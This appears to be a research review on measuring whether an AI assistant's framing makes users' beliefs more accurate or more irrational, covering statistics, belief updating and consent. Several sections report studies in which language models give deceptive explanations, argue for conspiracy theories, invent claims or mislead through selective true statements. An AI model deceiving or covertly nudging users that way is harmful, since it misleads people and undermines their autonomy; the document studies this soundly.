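*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) did include wrong answers. The researchers took true and false news headlines and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, complete the sentences "This is true because" and "This is false because", so that each headline had an honest explanation and a deceptive one. A professional fact-checker instructed the researchers, who each checked the material independently and settled disagreements by presenting evidence. They kept 28 headlines.

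The 589 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), giving 11,780 observations. They then saw the AI's feedback and could revise their rating. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also got an explanation.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Honest feedback moved people towards the truth, but deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones.

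That last comparison needs caution because Danry and colleagues had not planned it, and the limits of the rating scale may explain the result. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point, but a deceptive explanation can move her down by three. The size of a change in belief is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive honest explanations are, unless people start equally far from both ends of the scale.

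People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when a deceptive explanation didn't logically support its verdict than when it did. Logical flaws made no significant difference for true headlines. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

The five-point scale makes it hard to calculate a Brier score. One could convert a rating of 4 into a credence of 0.75, but participants never said they meant that. Because the effect of a frame may be small, it would be better to ask for credences directly.

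### Does truth have an advantage?

If people are generally more receptive to good evidence than to bad, a persuasive assistant will do more good than harm even if it sometimes argues for falsehoods. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept participants who answered between 25 and 75 per cent. GPT-4o was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated it again.

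One experiment had 814 participants and used the standard model. Another had 818 and added an instruction for the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A second AI system with web access rated the model's factual claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate).

| | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Accuracy of claims for | Accuracy of claims against |
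|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 77 | 89 |
| Told to use only accurate claims | +4.8 points | −11.2 points | 90 | 91 |

With standard instructions, arguing for the true side had no significant advantage. If a user gives a false theory a probability of 0.50, her Brier score is 0.25. If her belief then shifts by the average amount, her score becomes about 0.38 when the model argues for the theory and 0.14 when it argues against it. These scores average 0.26, so a model that picked its side at random would leave users about as far from the truth, on average, as they started.

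Restricting the model to accurate claims gave truth a clear advantage. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.30 and 0.15, with a mean of about 0.23. Part of the improvement came from the model not supporting the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The averages imply that belief rose by about 8 points in the rest, still less than under standard instructions.

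The comparison has a weakness, because every participant talked to a model that was arguing for one side. Some might have changed their rating just because they were asked a second time. If asking again lowered belief by two points, then the model with standard instructions would have actually raised belief by 13.9 points and lowered it by 10.9. A control group would reveal this drift, and *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that argue against conspiracy theories, included one.

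Costello and colleagues also note that some conspiracy theories are true. They use the theories as a stand-in for claims with little evidence. That seems reasonable for an average over hundreds of people, but the Brier scores above would be wrong for anyone who picked a true theory.

### Accurate answers and accurate beliefs

Checking what an assistant says is much easier than measuring what its users believe, but it isn't enough. When the model in Costello and colleagues' study argued for conspiracy theories, belief in them rose by an average of 8.2 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The researchers call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. An assistant could palter about a vaccine by describing ten genuine injuries in detail and never mentioning how many million people had the injection.

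A false claim can also make a user's belief more accurate. Suppose a user thinks that 1 person in 20 suffers severe side effects, when the true rate is 1 in 1,000. If an assistant wrongly tells her that the rate is 1 in 2,000 and she believes it, her estimate will be closer to the truth than before.

Users also sometimes fail to take in accurate answers. In *Confirmation bias*, people were right 71 per cent of the time after talking to the model, while the model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues' participants misread which side the AI took in almost 10 per cent of cases, and this made them much more likely to move away from its position.

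The largest study of an assistant's own accuracy is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models that were trying to persuade them. An AI fact-checker rated 466,769 of the models' claims and judged 81 per cent of them accurate. In a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

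The more persuasive models were often less accurate. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence made them 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as they could. But under the instruction to focus on facts, only 62 per cent of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

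This doesn't mean that falsehoods are more persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and models that made more claims tended to make more mistakes. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of claims also predicted how persuasive human experts were.

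Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with political positions, which limits how well their results apply to the Veridicality Condition. A person who moved ten points towards a policy after hearing several false claims may have believed those claims, or may have ignored them and responded to the accurate ones. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask participants whether they believed the claims.

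### Asking again weeks later

Danry and colleagues measured beliefs only right after the feedback. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained. An earlier experiment on conspiracy theories, which *Just the Facts* draws on, had a follow-up about 12 days later.

If 40 per cent of the effect remained in the vaccine example, the user's credence in the true claim would fall from 0.8 to 0.68, and her Brier score for that claim would be about 0.10 instead of 0.04. Her credence in the false claim would fall from 0.4 to 0.28, for a score of about 0.08. The average would be about 0.09, slightly better than the 0.10 she started with. But the two beliefs needn't fade at the same rate, and a user could easily forget the figure but keep the impression that nobody gets hurt.

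Some people won't answer the second survey, and those who distrusted the assistant may be the least willing to return. The developer should check whether the remaining users in each group started with similar credences. She should also ask whether they have read anything else about the vaccine, since an alarming answer might lead people to look for better information. That would also be an effect of the frame, though an indirect one.

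A later correction can also undo a change in belief. In the condition with standard instructions, Costello and colleagues followed the conversations that supported a theory with one that corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 14.6 points, ending slightly below where it had started. Users outside an experiment usually get no such correction.

### Where ground truth runs out

All of this requires claims with known answers, and people ask assistants about many things that don't have them.

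Some beliefs can be scored only once the outcome is known. In October, nobody knows whether this winter's flu vaccine will prevent more than half of the hospital admissions it could prevent. A developer can record users' credences then and score them in spring, but by that time she may have replaced the assistant. A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a forecast was sensible. If the vaccine prevents less than half, a well-informed credence of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.64, while an ignorant credence of 0.3 has an error of only 0.09. Adding more users doesn't help, because they are all forecasting the same winter. The developer needs many separate questions, and those that resolve quickly and clearly may not resemble the ones users care about most.

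In disputed science, there may be no agreed answer for years. Suppose studies conflict about whether a vaccine causes a rare nerve disorder. The developer could ask a panel of experts how probable they think it is that the vaccine causes the disorder, then score each user by the squared distance between the user's estimate and the panel's average. If the average is 0.7 and a user says 0.9, the score is 0.04. But this measures agreement with the panel, which may be wrong. If the experts have all relied on the same flawed studies, a frame that moves users towards the panel's average will still look like a success. The average can also hide a split. Half the panel might say 0.95 and the other half 0.45, so that no expert holds the view users are supposed to reach. Someone also has to choose the experts, which raises the question of who has the right to decide what counts as true for everyone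 else.

Value questions are harder still. Wu and colleagues' opinion task had no right answer, so they could measure only whether people moved towards the AI's opinion. Some philosophers think that claims such as "Schools should require vaccination" are true or false, but they have no agreed way of checking. A developer can instead use factual questions that bear on the issue as proxies. For school vaccination, she could ask users how often the disease spreads in classrooms and how often the vaccine causes harm.

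Users could answer all of these questions correctly and still have been steered on the policy, because people who agree on the facts can weigh parental choice and public health differently. The choice of proxy questions can also favour one side. A list with five questions about the disease and one about side effects would make a frame that emphasises the disease look more educational than it is.

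Proxy questions can still help show how a frame works. If a frame moves support for the policy by ten points but hardly changes users' answers about infection and harm, changes in those factual beliefs probably don't explain the shift. The developer would have reason to suspect that the wording changed how users weighed the considerations, which none of these scores can assess.

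## How could the irrationality of users' beliefs be measured?

A developer needs the right answers to her questions to test the Veridicality Condition, but she needs a standard of good reasoning to test the Not-More-Irrationality Condition. People can reason badly in several ways, so she could check whether users' judgements stay the same when the wording changes, whether their credences obey the rules of probability, whether they change their minds as much as the evidence warrants, and whether they still respond to new evidence. A user can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the choice of test partly determines which frames count as justified.

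### Does the judgement survive rewording?

Researchers could survey users who have read an answer about a vaccine, asking them whether fewer than 1 in 500 people suffer severe side effects and, later in the survey, whether more than 499 in 500 people avoid them. The two claims are equivalent, so a user who accepts one and rejects the other has made a mistake by the rules of logic and mathematics, which is the standard Miyazono uses.

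The developer has to reword the question here, because rewording the assistant's answer would necessarily give the positive and negative frames the same score. The scores can differ when the question is reworded, because one answer may help users understand the figure better than another.

Some users will change their answer even if the developer repeats the question word for word, because they were guessing or not paying attention. To measure this, she needs a separate group that gets the identical question twice. If 12 per cent of that group change their answer, and 30 per cent of users change theirs when the question is reworded, the wording accounts for roughly 18 percentage points. She should also leave some time between the two questions, since people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

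Alternatively, she could show each user only one wording and compare groups. Memory is then not a problem, but the comparison measures only the net effect. If 70 in 100 users accept the claim in one wording and 55 in 100 accept it in the other, then the answers of at least 15 in 100 depend on the wording. The real number could be much higher if each wording persuades some users who would reject the claim in the other.

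Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, made this kind of comparison among 391 people in the UK. Half rated a statement that penalty shootouts are a good way to decide football matches, and the other half rated a statement that they are a bad way. There were similar pairs of statements about universal basic income and weight-loss drugs. Participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated the statement again.

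People who saw the favourable statement reported more support for shootouts and for the drugs, but the wording did not significantly affect support for basic income. It also did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds after reading the comments. For example, average support for basic income fell by 0.43 points on a five-point scale with one wording and by 0.36 with the other.

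This suggests that a frame can change people's initial views without changing how they respond to arguments. But the evidence is limited, because the topics were matters of opinion and the comments were written by people rather than an AI. The initial difference may also reflect a tendency to agree with whatever statement one is shown. The statements also weren't exact opposites, since someone can deny that shootouts are a good method without thinking they are a bad one.

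Pohl and colleagues also had six language models play each participant. With three of the models, the wording did affect how much the simulated participants changed their minds. When Gemini 3 Flash played participants who had seen the statement in favour of basic income, support fell by 0.54 points, compared with 0.05 for the opposing statement. A developer therefore can't rely on simulated users to show how a frame affects real ones.

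Rewording tests don't detect irrational beliefs that are stable. Someone who thinks vaccines contain microchips will probably say so however the developer phrases the question. The tests can also wrongly count users as irrational, because users may reasonably infer something from a speaker's choice of words.

### Other details that shouldn't matter

The same method works for any detail that has no bearing on the right answer. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, used it to test whether a chatbot makes people more or less prone to well-known biases. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes a trial with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Some had no chatbot, some could consult one based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some had to see its advice before they answered.

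One question concerned sunk costs, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered. Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then heard about a better room that was free. Some had paid the full $300, and others only a $30 deposit. The free room was the better choice for both groups. Without a chatbot, the share who stuck with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher among those who had paid in full. The gap was 16 points among people who saw the chatbot's advice.

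The advice also reduced outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out. In one scenario, a taxi driver takes a route that makes 11 per cent of drivers late instead of one that makes 15 per cent late. Hearing that the passenger had missed a flight raised the share of people who wanted to switch to the worse route next time by 32 percentage points without the chatbot and by 10 percentage points with its advice.

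Another question closely resembled Miyazono's anchoring example. Participants saw either 100 or 50,000, which BIT told them was a random number, and then estimated how many babies are born in the US each day. The true figure is about 9,900. The higher number raised the median estimate by about 24,000 among people without a chatbot, but by at most about 2,000 among those who saw a chatbot's advice.

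The chatbot made one bias worse. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print edition. Some also saw a decoy, the print edition alone at the same price as the expensive one. Adding the decoy reduced the share choosing the cheap subscription by about 10 percentage points without the chatbot and about 30 with its advice. When BIT tried out the chatbot, it could correctly identify the decoy as a sales trick and then still recommend the option the decoy was meant to sell.

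These results don't show that the chatbot made people better at reasoning. Someone given a good estimate of the number of births no longer needs to guess, so the random number has less influence. When BIT took the chatbot away and asked about a gym membership and a cinema ticket, the groups did not differ significantly in the decoy or sunk-cost effects. That included people who had used a version designed to make them reflect instead of giving them answers.

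In the group without a chatbot, 94 per cent also finished the survey, compared with 70 per cent of those who had to see its advice. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, this difference in dropout could substantially shrink or reverse some of the effects.

### Do the user's credences fit together?

A user may also hold credences that can't all be reasonable. Suppose she is 0.80 confident that fewer than 1 in 500 people suffer severe side effects and 0.35 confident that 1 in 500 or more do. Exactly one of these claims is true, so her credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.15. If she acted on them, she would pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first claim is true and 35 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the second is true. She would spend $1.15 and get back $1 whichever claim is true.

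Credences also have to fit the logical relations between claims. If fewer than 1 in 500 people suffer severe side effects, then fewer than 1 in 100 do, so users should be at least as confident in the second claim as in the first. A developer could ask about several related claims, measure how far each user's credences are from being consistent, and compare the averages between frames. She should spread the questions through the survey, since users who see two opposite claims together may calculate one credence from the other.

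Coherence tests fit Miyazono's standard well, but they are easy to pass. A user who is 0.99 confident that a safe vaccine is deadly and 0.01 confident that it isn't would pass, because the two numbers add up to 1. People who reason well can also make small errors when they round their numbers.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) collected credences that could be used for a less obvious coherence test. Their 240 American participants used a simulated AI for three tasks. Before each task, participants said how likely the AI's next answer was to be right. They also said how likely they would think the answer after that was to be right if the next one turned out to be right, and if it turned out to be wrong.

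Suppose someone has a credence of 0.60 and says it would rise to 0.68 after a right answer and fall to 0.48 after a wrong one. She thinks a right answer has a 0.60 chance, so her expected later credence is 0.60 × 0.68 + 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.60, which matches her present credence, as it should. If she had said 0.75 and 0.60 instead, her expected later credence would be 0.69. She would expect to become more confident, so she should be more confident now.

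*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed this experiment and used these hypothetical credences for 440 of the 720 combinations of participant and task. Many of the other 280 failed basic checks, such as whether a right answer would leave the person more confident than a wrong one. Some of the 280 may still have been coherent, because it can be consistent to say that one more answer wouldn't change your mind.

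### How far should a user change her mind?

A developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far evidence should move a user's belief, but only if she knows what the user believed beforehand and how strongly the evidence bears on the question. Biswas and colleagues designed their tasks to provide both. The simulated AI was right 30 per cent of the time when checking grammar, 60 per cent when planning travel and 90 per cent when answering questions about pictures. Participants saw ten answers in each task, learned after each one whether it was right, and then rated again how likely the AI was to be right.

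The benchmark treats a person's starting credence as if it came from answers she had already seen. The user who would move from 0.60 to 0.68 after a right answer, or to 0.48 after a wrong one, behaves as if she had seen four answers, 2.4 of them right. One more right answer makes that 3.4 out of 5, or 0.68, so the Bayesian step is 0.08. Biswas and colleagues compared people's actual changes with these steps and found a slope of 0.52, with a standard error of 0.06. On average, people moved about half as far as they should have, which would take this user to about 0.64.

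The reanalysis complicates this result because participants gave exactly the same rating as before in 67.3 per cent of cases. On the version of the benchmark used in the reanalysis, the slope was 0.49 overall but 0.95 among the ratings that changed. Biswas and colleagues warn that the second figure doesn't show that people reason almost perfectly once they reconsider, because it leaves out every case in which they should have changed their rating and didn't. Some of those people may have ignored the evidence, while others may have become slightly more or less confident without bothering to move the slider.

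A Bayesian benchmark also depends on assumptions about what users had reason to believe. Participants who ended one task with a rating 10 points higher started the next task about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, because the AI's accuracy in one task was unrelated to its accuracy in another. But participants didn't know that, and because the same assistant helped them each time, it seems reasonable to take success at one task as some evidence of general competence.

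These experiments measured beliefs about how reliable an AI is, not about the claims it makes. To study a frame, a developer could invent a vaccine problem in which the evidence has a definite strength. The developer would tell users that a vaccine severely harms either 1 person in 1,000 or 5 in 1,000, with equal probability, and that exactly one person was harmed in a trial of 1,000. That result is about 11 times as likely if the vaccine is the safer kind, so users should be about 0.92 confident that it is.

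Half the users would read that 999 people were unharmed, and half would read that one was harmed. The developer could then see which group's beliefs ended closer to 0.92. However, few real questions have such exact probabilities, and users may reason differently about a puzzle than about their own health.

### Can anyone predict which way she will move?

The coherence of the user at 0.60 illustrates a requirement that applies even when nobody knows how strong the evidence is. From a rational person's own point of view, her expected later credence equals her present one:

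E(later credence | present credence) = present credence

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. If you expect tomorrow's news to make you more confident that a vaccine is safe, you already have a reason to be more confident today. You can expect to change your mind a great deal, but not in a particular direction.

A researcher can test this by asking many users for their credences before and after they receive evidence, and fitting a line:

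change in credence = a + b × earlier credence + error

If users are rational, the slope b should be zero. A positive slope means that confident users tend to become more confident and doubtful users more doubtful, as if they took everything to support what they already thought. A negative slope means that users tend to abandon their earlier views too readily. For example, if users who start at 0.30 rise to 0.40 on average, and those who start at 0.80 fall to 0.70, the slope is −0.4.

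*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this slope to measure entrenchment in language models rather than users. A second model reads a model's written reasoning and rates how confident it sounds at the beginning and at the end. The paper reports positive slopes on forecasts, questions of value and reviews of scientific papers. On questions with known answers, higher scores were also associated with less accurate conclusions. These results don't show how people respond to what a model tells them, and anyone applying the score to people would have to ask them for their credences.

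If a reassuring frame raised every user's credence by 0.10, the slope would be zero and only the constant a would change, so the slope alone would miss the frame's most obvious effect. But an average rise isn't necessarily irrational, because users who all read the same good news should become more confident. The martingale property concerns what users could expect before they knew the news, so a developer needs many questions to test it, some with reassuring answers and some with alarming ones.

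Even then, a predictable change in belief may not be irrational. Users who begin with an exaggerated fear of medicines will tend to become more confident in them as they learn the facts, and the developer can predict this even though the users can't. The test works best when users' starting credences are well calibrated for the questions on the list.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived another measure from the same property. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, explain it and apply it to language models. For a claim that is either true or false, a user with credence p has uncertainty p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when she is undecided and zero when she is certain. The measure compares how much her credence moves with how much uncertainty she gets rid of:

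excess movement = sum of squared changes in credence − (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end)

For a rational person, the expected difference between the squared change in belief and the fall in uncertainty is zero. The user who expects to move from 0.60 to either 0.68 or 0.48 has an expected squared change of 0.0096 (0.60 × 0.0064 + 0.40 × 0.0144). Her uncertainty is expected to fall by the same amount, from 0.24 to 0.2304.

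Excess movement is positive when a person's beliefs move more than her uncertainty falls. Suppose the probability a user assigns to a claim goes from 0.50 to 0.80, back to 0.60 and then up to 0.90 as she reads successive messages. The squared changes add up to 0.22, but her uncertainty has fallen by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09, so her excess movement is 0.06. A rational person could follow this path by chance, but an average well above zero across many users and questions would be harder to attribute to chance.

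Neither measure requires anyone to know the right answer or the strength of the evidence. But both have a serious gap. Someone who never changes her credence has a slope of zero and no excess movement, so a frame that made users ignore all new evidence would score perfectly.

### How noise distorts both measures

People don't report their credences exactly. A user who is really 0.70 confident might put the slider at 0.76 one day and at 0.68 the next, even though her belief hasn't changed. Across many users, reports that are too high by accident tend to fall and reports that are too low tend to rise, so the slope comes out negative and perfectly rational people appear to overreact.

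For rational users, Akke and colleagues show that the slope will tend towards:

b = −(variance of the noise) / (variance of real credences + variance of the noise)

Suppose the standard deviation of users' real credences is 0.2 and that of the noise is 0.1. The variances are then 0.04 and 0.01, so the slope is −0.01 / 0.05 = −0.20, even though everyone is rational. Noise also adds twice its variance, here 0.02, to the excess movement at each step. This is about double the movement that the user at 0.60 could rationally expect from one answer.

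Akke and colleagues confirmed the problem by adding noise to the beliefs of a simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly. The slope was −0.035 and the excess movement was 0.024, when both should have been zero. After correction, they were 0.002 and −0.001, neither distinguishable from zero.

Both corrections need at least three reports from each user. With three, the researcher corrects the slope by using the first report as a stand-in for the second, because the accidental error in the first doesn't affect the change from the second to the third. To correct the movement, she uses the fact that the two changes share the second report. If that report is too high by accident, the change before it is too large and the change after it is too small, and she can estimate the amount of noise from this pattern.

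The corrections assume that the errors in one report are unrelated to the errors in the next. People who always round up, or who repeat an old rating to save effort, break this assumption. Unchanged ratings also hide small changes in belief, which makes people look too stubborn rather than too changeable. In Biswas and colleagues' data, 67.3 per cent of ratings did not change, so this problem could matter as much as random noise.

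Miyazono's second condition requires only a comparison between two groups. If users report their credences equally badly after either frame, much of the distortion will be common to both groups and so won't bias the comparison. But the distortion will differ between the groups if one frame makes users more careless when they set the slider.

### Does she still respond to new evidence?

The most direct way to test whether a frame has made users unresponsive to reasons is to give them a good reason to change their minds. A developer could tell users who have read about a vaccine that a larger study found severe side effects in 20 people per 1,000, measure how far their confidence in the vaccine falls, and explain afterwards that she invented the study. She could tell other users something irrelevant, such as that the vaccine's packaging has changed, which should not affect their confidence.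 This comes close to testing what Grundmann calls rational control.

Comparing how far each group's confidence falls can mislead. Suppose the new study's result is four times as likely if the vaccine is unsafe as if it is safe. A rational user's confidence that the vaccine is safe should then fall by 0.21 if it starts at 0.90 (to about 0.69), but by 0.33 if it starts at 0.70 (to about 0.37). So if the reassuring frame leaves users more confident, their confidence should fall less. The developer should compare changes in the odds, which should fall to a quarter of their starting value in both cases.

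In the reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues looked at participants who never changed their ratings in 30 trials. The AI's successes and failures were as surprising to them as to everyone else. By the end of the tasks, their ratings were on average 0.295 away from the AI's real accuracy, compared with 0.211 for people who had changed their rating at least once. Some of these participants had probably stopped paying attention to the evidence, but we can't tell how many from the ratings alone, because people can learn something without changing the rating they report.

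A belief formed for a bad reason can also pass this test. Ken may trust a vaccine only because he heard an encouraging statistic, and still drop the belief as soon as a regulator withdraws the vaccine. The test would detect a frame that made him ignore the regulator, which is a worse fault but probably a rarer one.

### A trial of both conditions

A single trial could test both the truth and the rationality of users' beliefs. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 600 users to three groups of 200, which get the positive, negative or two-sided answer about a vaccine. All the users state their credences in the same mix of true and false claims, and she calculates each user's average Brier score, where lower is better. She then rewords one of the questions and records who changes their answer. All the figures below are invented, and the Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 in each group.

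| Frame | Mean Brier score | Standard error | Changed their answer after rewording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.18 | 0.014 | 30% (60 users) | 3.2 points |
| Negative | 0.22 | 0.014 | 30% (60 users) | 3.2 points |
| Two-sided | 0.17 | 0.014 | 18% (36 users) | 2.7 points |

A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if she repeated the trial with different users. For a mean, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of users, which is 0.2 / √200 = 0.014. For a share p, it is √(p(1 − p) / 200). To get the standard error of a difference between two groups, she adds the squares of their standard errors and takes the square root.

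The positive frame improves the Brier score by 0.04 compared with the negative frame, with a standard error of 0.02. This gain just meets the usual standard for statistical significance, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.079, so the real gain could be large or close to nothing. The same share of users changed their answers after rewording under each frame. Based on these figures, the developer could argue that the positive frame meets both conditions compared with the negative one.

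The positive frame does much less well against the two-sided answer, which is only a few words longer. Its Brier score is 0.01 worse, which is only half a standard error, so there is no sign that it brings users' beliefs closer to the truth. The share of users who changed their answers is 12 points higher, nearly three times the standard error of 4.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In this comparison, the positive frame fails the second condition, and there is no reason to think that it meets the first.

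Random clicking would not explain this gap if it were equally common in all the groups. If 12 per cent of users in each group would have changed their answer to an identical question, the wording would account for 18 points after the positive answer and 6 after the two-sided one, still a difference of 12 points.

Uneven dropout is a bigger threat, as in BIT's trial. Suppose 220 users had started with the two-sided answer and 20 had left because it was longer. If all 20 would have changed their answers, the share changing their answers would be 56 out of 220, or 25 per cent. The gap with the positive frame would then be only about 5 points, which chance could easily produce.

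### How much is "not more irrational"?

Under both the positive and the negative frame, 30 per cent of users changed their answers, but this doesn't show that the frames are equally good. The standard error of the difference is 4.6 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 points lower to 9 points higher for the positive frame. The positive frame could make 9 more users in every 100 sensitive to wording than the negative frame does, and a trial of this size might not detect it.

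Finding no significant increase in the trial isn't enough to show that a frame meets the condition. If it were, a developer could pass almost any frame by testing it on very few people. With 20 users per group, the uncertainty would be about 28 points either way.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they want to show that a cheaper drug is no worse than the standard one. They choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would disregard, and require the whole confidence interval to fall below it. If the developer's margin were 5 points, the positive frame would fail in this trial, because the interval extends to 9, but with a margin of 10 points it would pass. She has to choose the margin before she sees the results, because otherwise she could pick one that gave the result she wanted.

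A smaller margin requires a larger trial. If the true rate were 30 per cent under both frames, she would need about 1,300 users per group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an increase of 5 percentage points. For a margin of 2 points, she would need more than 8,000 per group. Taken literally, Miyazono's condition excludes any increase, however small, and no trial could establish that.

She can't use statistics to decide which margin is acceptable. Five points on a rewording test might mean that a few more users hesitate over an oddly phrased question, or that a few more make a worse decision about their health. To choose a margin, she has to decide how large a risk of added irrationality is worth taking for more accurate beliefs. Miyazono's second condition was supposed to make that kind of trade-off unnecessary.

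## Do the two conditions leave out the user's autonomy?

Users could still object to a frame that passed a trial like that one, even if the trial used a strict margin. A nudge can meet Miyazono's conditions without anyone agreeing to it and without making people better at judging the next claim they hear.

### Does a framing effect undermine consent?

A surgeon tells a patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation, and she agrees to it. If he had told her that 10 per cent die, she would have refused. Chwang argues in *Consent's Been Framed* that her consent may be invalid, meaning that it isn't enough to make the operation permissible.

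Chwang's argument starts from a view most medical ethicists hold, that a patient's consent can be invalid if her surgeon kept quiet about a serious risk that would have made her refuse. He suggests that medicine has this rule because a great deal is at stake and patients can't easily find and judge medical information for themselves. He thinks both reasons extend to framing. When the stakes are high, it matters that the patient decides autonomously, and she is less likely to do so if her answer depends on the choice of words. We can also expect someone on a medical team to know about framing effects, even if the surgeon doesn't.

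Chwang doesn't apply this standard everywhere. If a customer buys a bicycle after hearing that 90 per cent of riders are satisfied, the sale is valid even if hearing that "10 per cent are dissatisfied" would have put her off. The sale would also be valid if the seller had never mentioned the risk of injury.

According to Chwang, the philosopher Jason Hanna concludes more radically that framing effects give us reason to attach less moral importance to consent in general. Shlomo Cohen thinks that doctors may sometimes use frames to steer patients towards treatment that benefits them. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* defends a view close to Cohen's with the example of a furniture seller who truthfully says that 90 per cent of his couches last more than five years, because he knows this wording sells more couches. The buyer has surely consented. Doctors, unlike furniture sellers, have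 a duty to benefit their patients. On this view, a doctor who uses framing to steer a patient into a needless procedure wrongs her by failing in that duty, but her consent is as valid as the buyer's.

Chwang could accept everything in this story about the couch. The disagreement is over whether consent to surgery has to meet a stricter standard, and the rule about hidden risks suggests that it does. Anyone who uses the couch case to draw a conclusion about surgery has to explain why ignorance can invalidate consent to surgery but not consent to buying a bicycle, while framing doesn't invalidate either.

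Part of the problem may be that people misunderstand the numbers. BMJ's *How treatment framing can mislead* (2024) describes research by Mandel, who found that many people read "90 survive" as "at least 90 survive" and "10 die" as "at least 10 die". A patient who reads the sentences this way expects 90 or more survivors after the first and 90 or fewer after the second. Her surgeon, or an AI assistant, could correct this by saying "exactly 90 survive and exactly 10 die".

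For any effect that remains, Chwang recommends "debiasing" patients, that is, removing the effect before they decide. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* gives reasons to doubt that this works. It cites the bioethicist Blumenthal-Barby, who found little evidence that teaching people about their biases removes them, and notes that a doctor who gives both wordings still has to say one of them first. This may be too pessimistic about framing in particular, since in the studies Druckman reviewed, the effect tended to disappear when people gave a reason for their choice. An assistant could easily ask a user for her reasons before she books the operation.

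### Could users agree to the nudge itself?

An assistant can also ask permission, which a cafeteria manager can't easily do with every customer. Someone who knows that she panics at any mention of death could tell her assistant to describe medical risks in whatever way leaves her with the most accurate impression. The nudge would then not be paternalistic, because she asked for it, and Miyazono's two conditions would be a reasonable guide to carrying out her request.

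This is the best reply to the objection from consent, but it covers only users who have asked. Chwang points out that a doctor normally needs a patient's consent and can't rely on the fact that she would have agreed. He allows exceptions for emergencies, and an assistant might similarly choose calming words for a user with chest pain without discussing it first. A question about a vaccine is rarely that urgent. So the developer can't justify a frame by claiming that most users would approve of it if they thought about it, and a sentence deep in the terms of service is hardly a better justification.

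What the user thinks she has asked for also matters. "Give me unbiased answers" could be a request for both wordings or for a slant that counteracts her own. If she is too frightened of vaccines, the first reading calls for a balanced answer and the second for a reassuring one. The developer would have to explain the difference when she turns the feature on, and that explanation has a frame too. "Would you like help seeing risks accurately?" will probably attract more people than "May we choose words for their effect on what you believe?", but the second question describes the nudge better.

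### Who deserves the credit for a true belief?

Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, argues that even a benign and fully transparent nudge takes away some autonomy. In one of his examples, a man keeps kosher but sometimes gives in to bacon at lunch. The cafeteria owner moves the bacon away from eye level, and the man chooses something else. He remains in control, which Enoch calls sovereignty, because he could easily take the bacon. He also lives up to a deep commitment, which Enoch calls non-alienation. But he keeps that commitment largely because of where the owner put the bacon, not because he is in control.

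Enoch borrows this structure from theories of knowledge. If a skilled archer hits the target by a fluke, the shot isn't a full achievement. The same is true of someone who reasons well but arrives at a true belief by luck. A user might understand statistics, be free to doubt what she reads, and end up with a true belief about a vaccine. But if she got there mainly because a developer picked the reassuring wording, she hasn't achieved much by holding that belief.

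Enoch doesn't claim that this makes every nudge wrong, and he thinks autonomy comes in degrees. A single reassuring sentence takes away very little of the user's autonomy. To show that nudging does take some away, he describes a person who brings up holidays only after a good dinner, when his partner is more likely to agree. Doing this once matters little, but a relationship in which almost every conversation works this way is plainly defective. Someone who consults an assistant many times a day is closer to being in that relationship than to having the single dinner.

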